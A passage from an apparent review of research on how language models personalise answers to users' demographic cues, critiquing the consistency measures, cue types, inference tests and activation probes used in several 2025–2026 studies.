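The ranking also depends on whether the user's own conversation is compared with a stranger's by division or by subtraction. By subtraction, Qwen2.5-72B comes first with 0.014, just ahead of QwQ-32B with 0.013, but the published distances are rounded to three decimals, so the order of these two could easily be reversed. Division puts QwQ-32B ahead because its answers vary less overall, and 0.013 is a larger share of 0.125 than 0.014 is of 0.190. Neither calculation is clearly better, since subtraction measures how many points of mismatch the user's own conversation removes and division measures what share it removes.

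Random pairing may understate consistency because some strangers are similar. Two users chosen at random may both be in their forties with a bachelor's degree, and a model that adapts consistently should answer similarly for them. Such pairs reduce the distance for strangers and push the ratio towards 1. A fairer test would pair strangers who differ in specific attributes, such as a 28-year-old's profile with a 62-year-old's conversation, while keeping education and occupation the same.

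A ratio below 1 also doesn't prove that the model responded to demographics. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found that differences in models' answers after real conversations came mainly from the conversations' topics, not from inferences about the user. Zhong and colleagues limited this problem by making every conversation about careers, but a nurse and an accountant still ask about different things. A nurse's conversation could match a nurse's profile because both mention hospitals, even if the nurse's age, education or nationality had no effect on the model's answers.

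### What the option counts leave out

Zhong and colleagues used Earth Mover's Distance to compare how often a model chose each option, without matching the answers by question. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 5, a model answers two questions with 1 and 5 when given the profile, and with 5 and 1 when given the conversation. Both answers have changed as much as the scale allows, but the distance is 0 because each set contains one 1 and one 5.

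The four-question example shows the same weakness. If the conversation answers were 5, 3, 2 and 2 instead of 2, 2, 3 and 5, the distance would still be 0.75, but the answers would differ from the profile answers by an average of 1.75 points per question. The distance is the smallest average change that could explain the two sets of counts. QwQ-32B's 0.112 therefore means its answers moved by at least 2 points in total over the 18 questions, and they may have moved much more.

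The paper justifies the measure on the grounds that the options are ordered and the questions are independent. The order is a good reason to use Earth Mover's Distance for a single question, because this measure counts a change from 1 to 5 as larger than a change from 1 to 2. But the independence of the questions is a reason to analyze them separately rather than pool their answers.

Pooling is especially doubtful because the numbers don't always mean the same thing. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), option 1 means "of utmost importance" in the questions about an ideal job and private life, "strongly agree" in those about managers and rules, and "never" in the one on how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. Only 14 of the module's 24 questions use the importance scale, so at least four of the 18 in the experiment must use another.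 A model could switch from calling thrift "of utmost importance" to strongly agreeing that company rules should never be broken, and the count of 1s would stay the same.

Counting one person's answers across all questions also does not produce any of the cultural dimension scores that researchers use the module to calculate, according to Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module*. Zhong and colleagues list the survey's few questions and narrow scope among their study's limitations, and note that others have criticised the survey as too simple. They chose it because its questions about work suited the career-advice conversations.

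Using only the chosen options also discards the probabilities the researchers collected, so the distance misses any change in probabilities that leaves the choice the same. It can exaggerate a tiny change, too. If the probabilities of options 2 and 3 go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the choice moves by a full point.

### Differences in wording and content

Along with the format, the instruction changed from a request for personalised answers to "Assume you are me", and the question changed from the third person to the first. Zhong and colleagues chose these wordings because they sounded natural in each setting. They acknowledge relying on experience and a few trial cases, because such prompts had no established guidelines, and they say later research should test other wordings.

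The random pairing doesn't fully remove the effect of wording, even though a stranger's conversation comes with the same "Assume you are me" prompt as the user's own. If a model answers every question with 2 for Anna's profile and 3 for Ben's, and the conversation prompt raises every answer by one point, it answers 3 for Anna's conversation and 4 for Ben's. Each profile is then 1 point from the same user's conversation. Anna's profile is 2 points from Ben's conversation and Ben's profile is 0 points from Anna's, so the average distance for strangers is also 1. The ratio is therefore 1.000, although Ben's answers are one point higher than Anna's in both formats.

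The published ratios could therefore understate how consistently the models respond to differences between users. Qwen2.5-7B's ratio of 1.000 shows that a user's own conversation gave no better match on this measure than a randomly paired one, but not that the model responds to users in unrelated ways across the two formats. The different wordings could also create inconsistency unrelated to the format. An instruction to personalise might make a model respond more strongly to age than an instruction to take the user's place, and the random pairing can't correct for that.

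The conversations also contain information that the profiles lack. When QwQ-32B estimated how important free time would be to the chief technology officer, its written reasoning on the conversation referred to his plans for long-term growth and the chatbot's earlier advice about continuous learning, neither of which was in his profile. If a user's stated ambitions change the answer, the model may be making good use of the conversation, and a perfect match with the profile would mean that it had ignored them. The chatbot's advice is harder to defend as a reason for a different answer. Zhong and colleagues raise a related concern, that GPT-4o's style in the chatbot's turns may have influenced the models they tested.

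### A better measure of consistency

A better experiment would keep the instruction and the question identical and change only how the model receives the attributes. Tonneau and colleagues come close to this for most of their cues by placing a name, a description or an earlier conversation before an unchanged prompt. Researchers could also test both of Zhong and colleagues' instructions with both formats to separate the effect of "Assume you are me" from the effect of the conversation.

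Researchers should compare the two formats one question at a time, checking whether the users who get higher answers when the model is shown their profiles also get higher answers when it is shown their conversations. Suppose a model's answers for four users are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with profiles, and 2, 3, 4 and 5 with conversations. The correlation is 1, because the conversation format raises every answer equally and the differences between users stay the same. Lin's concordance coefficient, which is also lowered by a difference in the averages or the spread, is 0.71. Reporting both would separate a general effect of the format from inconsistent treatment of particular users.

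This approach gives no credit to a model that ignores its users. If a model answers 3 for everyone, the correlation is undefined because the answers don't vary. A model that changes its answers very slightly, but identically in both formats, would still get a perfect correlation and a perfect ratio of 0. Any consistency score therefore needs a measure of sensitivity beside it, such as how much the answers to each question vary between users. Researchers could also leave out questions on which the profile makes no more difference than a paraphrase or a placebo does, because the model isn't adapting its answers to those questions.

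Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used several of these methods on a related problem. They asked models to play a persona, rate its personality on six traits, choose what it would do in 30 situations and answer open questions. They compared the self-ratings with the behaviour trait by trait. For 75 fictional characters and public figures, the average correlation between the self-ratings and the open answers was 0.71, but the concordance was only 0.59. Personas with higher self-ratings tended to behave accordingly, but the levels matched less closely than the correlation alone would suggest.

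Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a persona's behaviour matched its own self-ratings better than those of the other 74. The situational choices identified the right persona 15% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. On average, the right persona was 14% of the way down the ranking, compared with halfway by chance. Zhong and colleagues' random pairing uses the same idea, but a ranking shows how well the answers identify each individual, which an average distance can't. With 1,000 users who share a limited number of attributes, many profiles would be nearly interchangeable, so the position in the ranking would be more informative than exact matches. The experiment compares self-description with behaviour, so its correlations don't show how consistent models are between a profile and a conversation. Zhang and colleagues caution that some of the agreement may reflect the model's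 own response style.

The results also need confidence intervals, which Zhong and colleagues' 2025 table lacks. If the difference between a user's own conversation and a stranger's had a standard deviation of 0.1 across the 1,000 users, the standard error of a model's average would be about 0.003. QwQ-32B's difference of 0.013 would then be clearly above zero but indistinguishable from Qwen2.5-72B's 0.014. When Zhong and colleagues added significance tests in 2026, with different questions, even a ratio of 0.996 was statistically distinguishable from 1. With this many users, an adaptation too small to matter can be statistically significant, and an interval would show its size. To compute the intervals, researchers should resample the questions as well as the users, because 18 questions, mostly about work, are a small sample of what people ask a chatbot.

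## Consistency between names, dialect, conversation and stated identity

Two large experiments from 2026 tested whether models treat a group the same way whichever cue signals it, covering names and dialect as well as profiles and conversations. Weeber and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between every pair of cues, while Tonneau and colleagues report an average of 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. Much of this gap arises because the two teams correlated different quantities.

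### Six cues, ten personas and 10.5 million answers

Weeber and colleagues put 1,666 questions to seven models (GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5). Of these, 500 covered health, law, government benefits, politics and salaries. Another 500 were about whether a medical claim was true, and 500 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The remaining 166 were requests for a text on a political issue, and another model rated the stance of each text.

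Each of the ten personas had one attribute: gender (three personas), race or ethnicity (four) or age band (three). The model received this attribute through one of six cues. Four cues gave the persona's name or group in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two placed the question after an earlier conversation, written either by a real person with that attribute or by a language model. Each cue had five versions, and the researchers sampled three answers to each prompt. They collected 10,530,786 answers in total, including answers to prompts without a cue.

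To compare two cues, the researchers averaged the answers to each question over the samples and versions and calculated a rank correlation. Overall, the correlation was between 0.91 and 0.96 for every pair of cues. It was above 0.98 for salaries and lowest for the medical claims, at 0.73 to 0.90. Correlations between different models were lower than those between cues, at 0.68 to 0.88.

They then tested whether the average result differed between groups. The eight tasks and three kinds of attribute give 24 combinations for each cue.

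| Cue | Combinations with a significant group difference |
|---|---|
| Identity stated in the user's message | 20 |
| Identity stated in the system prompt | 10 |
| Conversation written by a person | 9 |
| Conversation written by a model | 4 |
| Name in the user's message | 4 |
| Name in the system prompt | 1 |

The paper reports the figures 20, 9 and 1. The other figures are counts of the combinations in its tables where at least one pair of groups differs significantly. This method can give slightly lower figures than the paper's own.

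The sizes of the differences show how much an audit's conclusion could depend on the cue.

| Difference between groups | Stated in the user's message | Conversation written by a person | Name in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to seek medical care, 55 and over minus 18–34 | +13.1 points | +0.3 points | +0.2 points |
| Recommended salary, 55 and over minus 18–34 | +$7,849 | −$177 | +$58 |
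| Told to seek medical care, Black minus White | +8.9 points | +1.3 points | −0.1 points |
| Agreement with Reddit's verdict, White minus Black | +4.0 points | −1.2 points | −0.1 points |

All four differences for stated identity are significant, as are the two race differences for conversations. None of the differences for names are significant. The last row shows the clearest conflict, because stated identity and real conversations both produce a significant difference, but in opposite directions.

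Real conversations produced group differences in nine combinations, but another cue produced exactly the same set of significant pairs in only two of them. That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, since one cue can fall just above the significance threshold and another just below it. The counts also depend on sample size. Each persona's average is based on 52,500 answers for a task with 500 questions but 10,500 for a task with 100, so a small difference is easier to detect in the Reddit disputes than in the legal questions.

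The conversation results have a more serious weakness, because each persona had only five conversations but the significance tests treated every answer as a separate observation. If one of the five was about a divorce, it could influence a fifth of that persona's answers to the Reddit disputes. Weeber and colleagues kept the user's other demographic attributes constant but did not control what people talked about. Some of the nine differences may therefore be due to the content of a few conversations rather than the users' demographic groups.

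### Shifts across 14.8 million prompts

Tonneau and colleagues studied fewer groups in more depth, focusing on Black and White users and male and female users in the United States. They expanded 501 questions about healthcare, salaries and legal rights into 14,440 by varying details such as the city or the wording of the request. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, and switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to save money.

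The names came from three lists with little overlap, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender. The conversations came from two datasets of real exchanges, each supplying 50 per combination. Stated identity came in 23 wordings. For dialect, GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American Vernacular English in 546 separate parts, and a native speaker checked every part and corrected two.

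The researchers calculated the shift for every question and correlated the shifts between cues that signalled the same group.

| Cues compared | Average correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| One list of names with another | 0.99 |
| One set of conversations with another | 0.92 |
| Names with stated identity | 0.84 |
| Conversations with other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Dialect with other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

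Dialect is the only cue that changes the wording of the question, while the others add text before it. This may help explain why dialect shifts have a low correlation with name shifts, but noise is probably also part of the reason. Each question had a single dialect version, which GPT-5.2 answered once and the open models three times. The shift for Black names averages over 100 names per list. Noise in one of two measurements pulls their correlation towards zero. If half the variation in the dialect shifts were noise and the name shifts had none, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as about 0.49.

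Noise can also have the opposite effect and make the cues look more alike than they are. Every shift for a question is calculated by subtracting the same baseline, the model's answer without a cue, which for GPT-5.2 also comes from a single run. If the model happened to answer "no" on that run to a question it usually answers with "yes", every cue would seem to push the answer towards "yes".

### Why answers agree more than shifts

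Correlating answers and correlating shifts can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a model answers "yes" to four questions at the rates below, and two cues for the same group shift those rates by equal amounts in opposite directions.

| Question | No cue | Cue A | Cue B | Shift, cue A | Shift, cue B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
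| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

The answers under the two cues correlate at 0.96. Their rank correlation, which is the measure Weeber and colleagues used, is exactly 1 because the answers fall in the same order under both cues. The shifts that the cues cause correlate at −1. The answers still correlate strongly because they vary far more from question to question than either cue shifts them. A model that recommends $140,000 for a software engineer and $45,000 for a museum educator will do so with almost any cue, which explains the correlation of 0.98 for salaries.

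A high correlation between answers is still useful because it shows that, for most questions, the cue makes little difference to what the user reads. But as with any uncorrected consistency score, a model that doesn't adapt to its users at all can also score highly. Correlating shifts removes the differences between questions, but it doesn't isolate the response to the group, because a shift also includes any effects the cue has regardless of the group it signals.

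### How much is the effect of any added text

Tonneau and colleagues also found that the shifts depended more on the kind of cue than on the user's group. With the same kind of cue, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98. With the same group but different kinds of cue, the correlation was about 0.66. Dialect lowers the second figure, but even names and stated identity, the most similar pair of cues, correlated at only 0.84.

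One reason is that cues of the same kind share most of their text. Names for Black and White users both appear in a line that begins "User name is", and conversations for both groups place long, friendly exchanges before the question. The average prompt had 42 words without a cue, 48 with a name, and 182 or 288 with a conversation, depending on the dataset. If a model answers differently after any long conversation, the shifts for Black and White users will match even if race has no effect on its answers.

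The shifts in answers for White and Black users were correlated at about 0.99 for names and conversations, so the shift for one group accounts for about 98% of the variation in the shift for the other. For stated identity the correlation was 0.89, which leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained. Most of the effect of a name or a conversation therefore seems unrelated to race, while stating race directly seems to have a larger race-specific effect. These percentages are rough, because noise in the shared baseline inflates the part the groups have in common and noise in the separate shifts reduces it.

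This also changes what the 0.99 correlation between lists of names means. Suppose adding a line with any name shifts the "yes" rates for four questions by +0.10, −0.10, +0.06 and −0.06. Black names from one list add further shifts of +0.01, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.01, and Black names from another list do the reverse. The total shifts for the two lists correlate at 0.97, even though the effects of race are exactly opposite. To test consistency towards a group, researchers would have to subtract the answers for White names from those for Black names on each question, then correlate these differences between lists. Both teams compare group differences only as averages over many questions.

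*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found the same imbalance in salary recommendations. It asked Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B salary questions after thousands of real conversations. The recommended salaries differed by up to $20,000 between conversations. Where demographic groups differed significantly, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. The group differences were also much smaller than the difference between asking with and without a prior conversation.

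A neutral version of each cue would separate the two effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) includes one for conversations. GPT-4o generated 50 sets of five-turn conversations on matched topics. In one version, each user turn hinted at the user's identity through details such as a cultural reference, food or hobby. In the other, a neutral phrase replaced each hint. Both versions ended with a request for five film recommendations. Hints that the user was Black or a child significantly changed the recommendations in all five models tested, while hints that the user was White had no significant effect in any of them.

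A group-specific effect can therefore remain after researchers remove the effect of having a conversation. But every turn of these conversations contained a hint about the user's identity, and stereotypes show easily in tastes in films. Ordinary conversations about other subjects contain far fewer hints, so Yan and colleagues' result is compatible with the tiny group differences in salary advice.

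### When the direction of a group difference reverses

For bias research, the most important question is whether the same group appears better treated regardless of the cue used. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average result for Black users by that for White users, so a ratio above 1 means more "yes" answers or higher salaries for Black users. They did this for each cue in nine cells, one for each combination of the three tasks and three models, and repeated it for women and men. They counted a reversal if two cues in a cell gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Reversals occurred in eight of the nine cells for race and in eight for gender.

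Many of these reversals are small. The ratios for race ran from 0.920 to 1.077 across all cells, and those for gender from 0.976 to 1.046. Legal advice from Llama 3.1 counts as a reversal for race, but its ratios ran from 0.950, a clear difference, to a value that rounds to 1.000, which is practically no difference. The ratios extend at least 1% both above and below equality in only three of the eight race cells and two of the eight gender cells. One of the larger reversals is in legal advice from GPT-5.2, where the race ratios ran from 0.959 to 1.024.

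The absolute effect of the cue was much larger. Averaged over questions, GPT-5.2 advised medical care 72% to 92% of the time, depending on the experimental condition, and recommended salaries from about $82,000 to $94,000. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts five times, the averages varied far less, so chance can't explain the spread. A cue that shifts the answers for every group by several points can easily hide or reverse a one- or two-point difference between groups.

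Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how often an audit with a single cue would mislead. In each cell, they compared each cue's conclusion with the one most cues supported, and found that 32.4% of cues disagreed with it for race and 22.6% for gender. They describe these as cases where an audit would get the direction wrong, but some of the disagreements are between finding a difference and finding none, since "no difference" was one of the three possible conclusions.

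The majority isn't a neutral standard either, because three of the seven or eight cues in most cells were lists of names, which behave almost identically. This helps explain why names seldom disagreed with the majority, while dialect did in six of the nine race cells, and it means that agreement with the majority doesn't show that names are more accurate. If most real users reveal their background through the way they write, dialect could be the better guide to how models treat them, even when it disagrees with most other cues.

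### Dialect against a declared identity

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of writing in a group's dialect with those of claiming to belong to the group. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response. In the declared version, the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the dialect version, the instruction was in African American Vernacular English or Singlish (Singaporean English), without any description of the user. The control was a plain instruction in standard English.

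Declaring a Black identity raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with declaring a White one. When dialect signaled the identity instead, the gap fell to 0.6 points. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and suggest that safety training makes models respond to explicit identity words but not to the same identity when it is only implied.

The result applies only to Gemma, because Qwen never refused. Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 openly declined to answer. The other 98% were "soft" refusals, such as asking the user for the full prompt. That could be a reasonable reply to half a sentence, but it doesn't explain why the refusal rate would depend on the user's race.

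| How the user asked | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Declared Black identity | 630 | 28% |
| Declared White or Singaporean identity (combined) | 848 | 19% |
| African American Vernacular English | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no description | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish | 16 | 1% |

African American Vernacular English produced slightly more soft refusals than the control, which was standard English without a self-description, but fewer than a declared identity did. Only Singlish produced fewer refusals than the control. Declaring a White or Singaporean identity also raised refusals well above the control, so most of the increase came from adding a self-description, which included an irrelevant job. Refusals rose further for users who declared a Black identity.

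The tone of the answers also shifted. On a 0-to-1 measure of negative attitudes, answers were 0.005 less negative for users who declared a Black identity than for those who declared a White one. When users signaled their identity through dialect instead, the difference reversed to 0.006 more negative. This reversal fits the pattern in the larger studies, but readers would find differences this small hard to notice.

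The experiment represented each dialect with a single scripted sentence, one of which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", and a model may react to that particular phrasing. It also didn't test what happens when someone both writes in dialect and mentions being Black.

### The system prompt and the user's message

Studies also disagree about how a cue's position in the input affects answers. Weeber and colleagues found more group differences when the identity was in the user's message than in the system prompt, and suggest that the later position gives it more influence. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) had found the opposite in six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

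One study asked six models to describe 50 demographic groups to users from each of those groups, and measured how much the negativity of the descriptions varied with the audience. On a scale from 0 to 1, the range was wider when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The models also ranked cases for scarce resources, such as organ transplants. In five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system prompt changed the rankings more, compared with giving no identity, than stating it in the user's message.

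But the wording of the cue changed along with its position. In the user's message, it was a plain statement such as "I am a Christian". The system prompt identified the user and also instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That invites the model to take on the group's viewpoint, and some models did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who serve to maintain the status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message gave the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a question about organ transplants in imitation slang after the system prompt identified the user as Black. Weeber and colleagues gave no such instruction in either position.

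The two studies also measured different things. A range depends on the two most extreme audiences out of 50, while a test of average accuracy or advice compares three or four groups. GPT-4o-mini, the only model in both studies, is the exception in Neumann and colleagues' results, because stating the identity in the system prompt made practically no difference to its range (−0.003). The studies therefore don't conflict on the one model they share, at least for descriptions with a stated identity.

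One of the five phrasings that Weeber and colleagues used for stated identity, "You are talking to a ... person", is the same in both positions. Comparing the existing answers to that phrasing alone would show the effect of position without a change of wording. Until someone does this, the extra instruction is the most likely explanation for the conflict.

### Clean cues and realistic cues

A stated identity is the easiest cue to isolate, because a researcher can replace "Black" with "White" and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. It also produced the most group differences in Weeber and colleagues' experiment. They argue that it may exaggerate adaptation, because people rarely make such statements and a model may take one as a request for a tailored answer. They regard conversations written by real people as the most realistic cue, with the highest external validity (the extent to which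 results hold outside the experiment).

Tonneau and colleagues point out that realistic cues convey more than the attribute being tested. A name can suggest social class as well as race. A conversation adds a topic, a tone and a few hundred words, and a dialect changes the grammar and formality of the request. This makes it harder to attribute a change in the answer to the user's group. They also found that the models rarely identified a user as Black unless the prompt stated it, so some effects of realistic cues probably don't depend on the model recognising the group.

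*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) argues that names are unreliable signals and can't represent every kind of attribute, so it replaces them with characteristics, such as wrinkles as a sign of age. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) recommends choosing signals that suit the task and could plausibly occur in a user's chat history. It predicts that explicit statements and rich hints will have stronger and more consistent effects than weak hints, because the model has less to infer.

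A stated identity can be a realistic cue if it comes from a chatbot's memory. Conversations with real people can be more artificial than they seem. In one of the datasets that both teams used, many participants were told to discuss their values or a controversial subject, and the researchers then added an unrelated question about a salary or a symptom. Real users also send several cues at once, and the effects don't simply add up. When Yan and colleagues combined hints about two attributes, such as race and age, film recommendations changed 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes.

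Both teams recommend testing several cues before making a claim about bias or personalisation. Weeber and colleagues say researchers should also vary the tasks and wordings, and developers should do the same before releasing a model. Tonneau and colleagues want researchers to report results for each cue and the range across cues, because a pooled average would hide reversals. They also propose auditing how strongly each cue signals the group to the model, how it changes the language of the prompt, and which other social attributes it suggests.

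Testing more cues will not resolve a disagreement between them. If stated identity favours White users by 4 points and conversations favour Black users by 1.2, the average matches the effect of neither cue. Testing a neutral version of each cue would show which differences are responses to the group. Estimating the effect on actual users would also require data on how often people state their race, write in a dialect or let a memory feature keep their details, which neither experiment collected.

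## What the model infers about the user and how it reaches the answer

A model can adapt to a user's group in two steps: it infers the group from a cue, then uses that inference when it answers. Either step can make its answers inconsistent across cues. Suppose a model recommends a salary $1,000 higher whenever it infers that the user is Black. If it recognises 99% of Black users who state their race but only 10% of those who write in dialect, stating race raises the average recommendation by $990 and dialect raises it by $100. The model uses the inference identically in both cases, so the inconsistency comes from recognition. Another model might recognise the group equally well from both cues but change its answer only when the user states their race.

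A cue can also change the answer without the model inferring anything about the user. A conversation about luxury travel might raise a salary recommendation simply because it mentions expensive things.

### Asking the model who the user is

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether their three models recognised the user's race by showing them the prompts from the main experiment and asking them to choose "Black", "White" or "Unknown". The researchers told the models that most of the prompts contained demographic cues and that they should guess even from weak signals. The table shows how often the models identified a user as Black when the cue signalled a Black user.

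| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Names (three lists) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% | 0% |
| Conversations (two datasets) | 0.2% | 0.1–1.7% | 0% |

Without a cue to the user's race, Llama and OLMo2 almost always answered "White", while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". Llama therefore labelled nearly all White users correctly when given their names or conversations, but only because White was its default. The low recognition rate for Black users helps explain why names and conversations shifted the answers for Black and White users in almost the same way.

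A stronger model did little better with real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* asked Kimi K2.6 to guess seven attributes of the users in 7,481 conversations. The model beat always guessing the most common group for only two attributes, gender (59% against 50%) and English proficiency (70% against 59%). It scored 33% for education, no better than random guessing. It guessed too often that users were male, aged 18 to 34 and native speakers.

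These tests put the question about the user in a separate prompt. A model could detect a user's race while giving medical advice but not identify it when asked, or it could guess the user's race when asked without that guess affecting its advice.

### Whether the inference predicts the answer

Tonneau and colleagues used regressions to connect the model's guesses with its advice. The regressions estimated how the answer varied with each of three factors while the other two stayed the same: the race the model inferred, the race the cue was meant to signal, and the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the school grade a reader needs to understand the text. They compared versions of the same question, so differences between jobs or symptoms could not affect the result.

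The inferred race significantly predicted the answer in seven of the nine task-model combinations, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the cued race. Llama was 5 percentage points more likely to advise medical care when it inferred that a user was Black instead of White, while the cued race made a difference of 0.4 points. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more to users it inferred were Black, compared with $238 more to users cued as Black. But in GPT-5.2's medical and legal advice, only the cued race made a difference, of about 1 point in each.

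Reading level was significant in all nine combinations, though the direction of the association varied. Each additional grade was associated with a recommended salary $400 higher from OLMo2 and $254 lower from GPT-5.2. Conversations raised the reading level by about five grades, which on this estimate would add about $2,000 to OLMo2's recommendation. Some of that increase may come from length or tone, because conversations also made the prompts more polite and several times longer. When Tonneau and colleagues also controlled for length, vocabulary, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, inferred race remained significant in four of the nine combinations. In Llama's legal advice, the effect of inferred race fell from 4.1 points to 0.4.

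These are correlations, and the same feature of a text could affect both the model's guess about the user and its advice. A spelling such as "bruizin'" might make a model more likely to answer "Black" and also change how serious the symptom sounds. In a regression on the dialect prompts alone, Llama's recommended salaries were $11,057 lower when it inferred that the user was Black, although the main regression had found them $427 higher. The lower figure could be misleading because the dialect regression compared questions about different jobs, and Llama may have been more likely to infer a Black user when the job was poorly paid. Even in the main regressions, all the factors together explained less than 5% of the variation in Llama's answers to the same question.

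OLMo2 is the clearest case of a cue changing a model's answers without a measurable inference about the user. It never identified a dialect user as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model. Its ratios of Black to White outcomes were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three tasks, with standard English as the White reference. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the form of the language can affect the answer by itself. However, OLMo2 also failed to identify the race of a third of the users whose prompts stated it outright, so its guesses are a poor measure of the information it picks up from a prompt.

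### Topic, emotion and other features of a conversation

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* tested which features of a conversation best predicted the answers to later questions. The features were topic, emotions, sentiment, politeness, reading ease and length, along with the user's demographics. Topic was generally the best predictor. Politeness and demographics also had some influence, but emotion and reading ease were not among the most predictive kinds of feature.

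In the dataset with the most detailed topic labels, the features together explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Users who talked about luxury travel tended to get higher salary recommendations, and those who talked about budget travel or a job search tended to get lower ones. Some associations have no obvious explanation. For instance, users who had discussed pets were more likely to be advised to see a doctor.

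The group itself had little effect on the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended. These are the average differences in recommended salary between paired users.

| Pair of users | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

A different topic added about $180 to the difference, and a different group added $3 to $14. Most of the difference was present even when topic and group both matched. The dataset's 22 topic labels are broad, so two conversations about travel can have very different contents.

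Conversation topic can produce differences between groups because groups talk about different things. Younger users discussed job searches more often, and job-search conversations led to lower recommended salaries, so younger users received slightly lower recommendations on average. This could happen without the model inferring anyone's age. But topic accounts for only part of the group differences. Including it in the regressions reduced the influence of demographic features by a median of about 14%.

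### Probes and what they can show

A model's answers show only part of the information it has encoded about a user, so some researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something, such as the user's gender, from those numbers. If the probe can predict gender in new conversations, the activations contain information about gender.

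In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama 2 Chat 13B to predict users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from conversations written by language models. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. A dashboard called TalkTuner showed users these predictions during a chat and let them change what the model appeared to assume about them. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and said there were none.

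A probe can decode an attribute that the model doesn't use in its answer. Activations carry a great deal of information about the text, and much of it may not affect a given answer. The probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the attribute. Chen and colleagues' conversations came from models told to portray, for example, a male or wealthy user, and these portrayals probably contain stereotypes. A probe trained on them could learn to detect mentions of cars or golf instead of gender or wealth.

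Changing the activations is a better test because it shows whether the answer changes too. Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards opposite groups and asked GPT-4 to match the two answers to the groups. Probes trained on the model's activations as it prepared to name the attribute read the attributes slightly more accurately than probes trained on the end of the user's last message. But pushing along the second set's directions changed the answers more reliably, with success rates of 93% to 100% against 80% to 93%. The direction that best reveals an attribute is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects the answer. The experiment shows that the model can respond to a strong artificial push, but it doesn't show whether the signal in an ordinary conversation is strong enough to change the answer.

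Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained their probes on introductions that either stated the user's group or gave no information about it, to avoid training them on stereotypes. They then compared scripted conversations in which users asked about neutral or stereotypical foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, the probe classified 98.8% of users as Asian in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

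Direct questions alone would have missed almost all of this. When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. Indirect requests revealed more. For example, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture". Tonneau and colleagues' low recognition rates are therefore less conclusive, because an association may affect a model's writing even if the model doesn't report it.

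Results are much weaker for ordinary conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* trained probes on real conversations, and most did better than guessing in some later layers. But the best scores were only about 40 out of 100 with all the groups included, and about 70 when the probe had to separate two equally common groups. One conversation about a holiday gives a model far fewer cues about the user than six rounds of concentrated stereotypes.

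### From an internal difference to different films

Yan and colleagues went further by linking activations to a specific change in the output. For each of the matched pairs of conversations described earlier, one with hints about the user's identity and one neutral, they took the activations at the final token of the request for films and subtracted the neutral one from the one with hints. They then calculated the relative size of the difference:

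s = ‖A(hints) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

Here A is the list of activations at one layer, and the double bars mean its length as a vector. To find the layers that mattered, they reran each neutral conversation with one layer's final activation replaced by the one from the version with hints. If this moved the next-token probabilities towards those of the version with hints, that layer contributed to the difference. They averaged s over the ten most influential layers.

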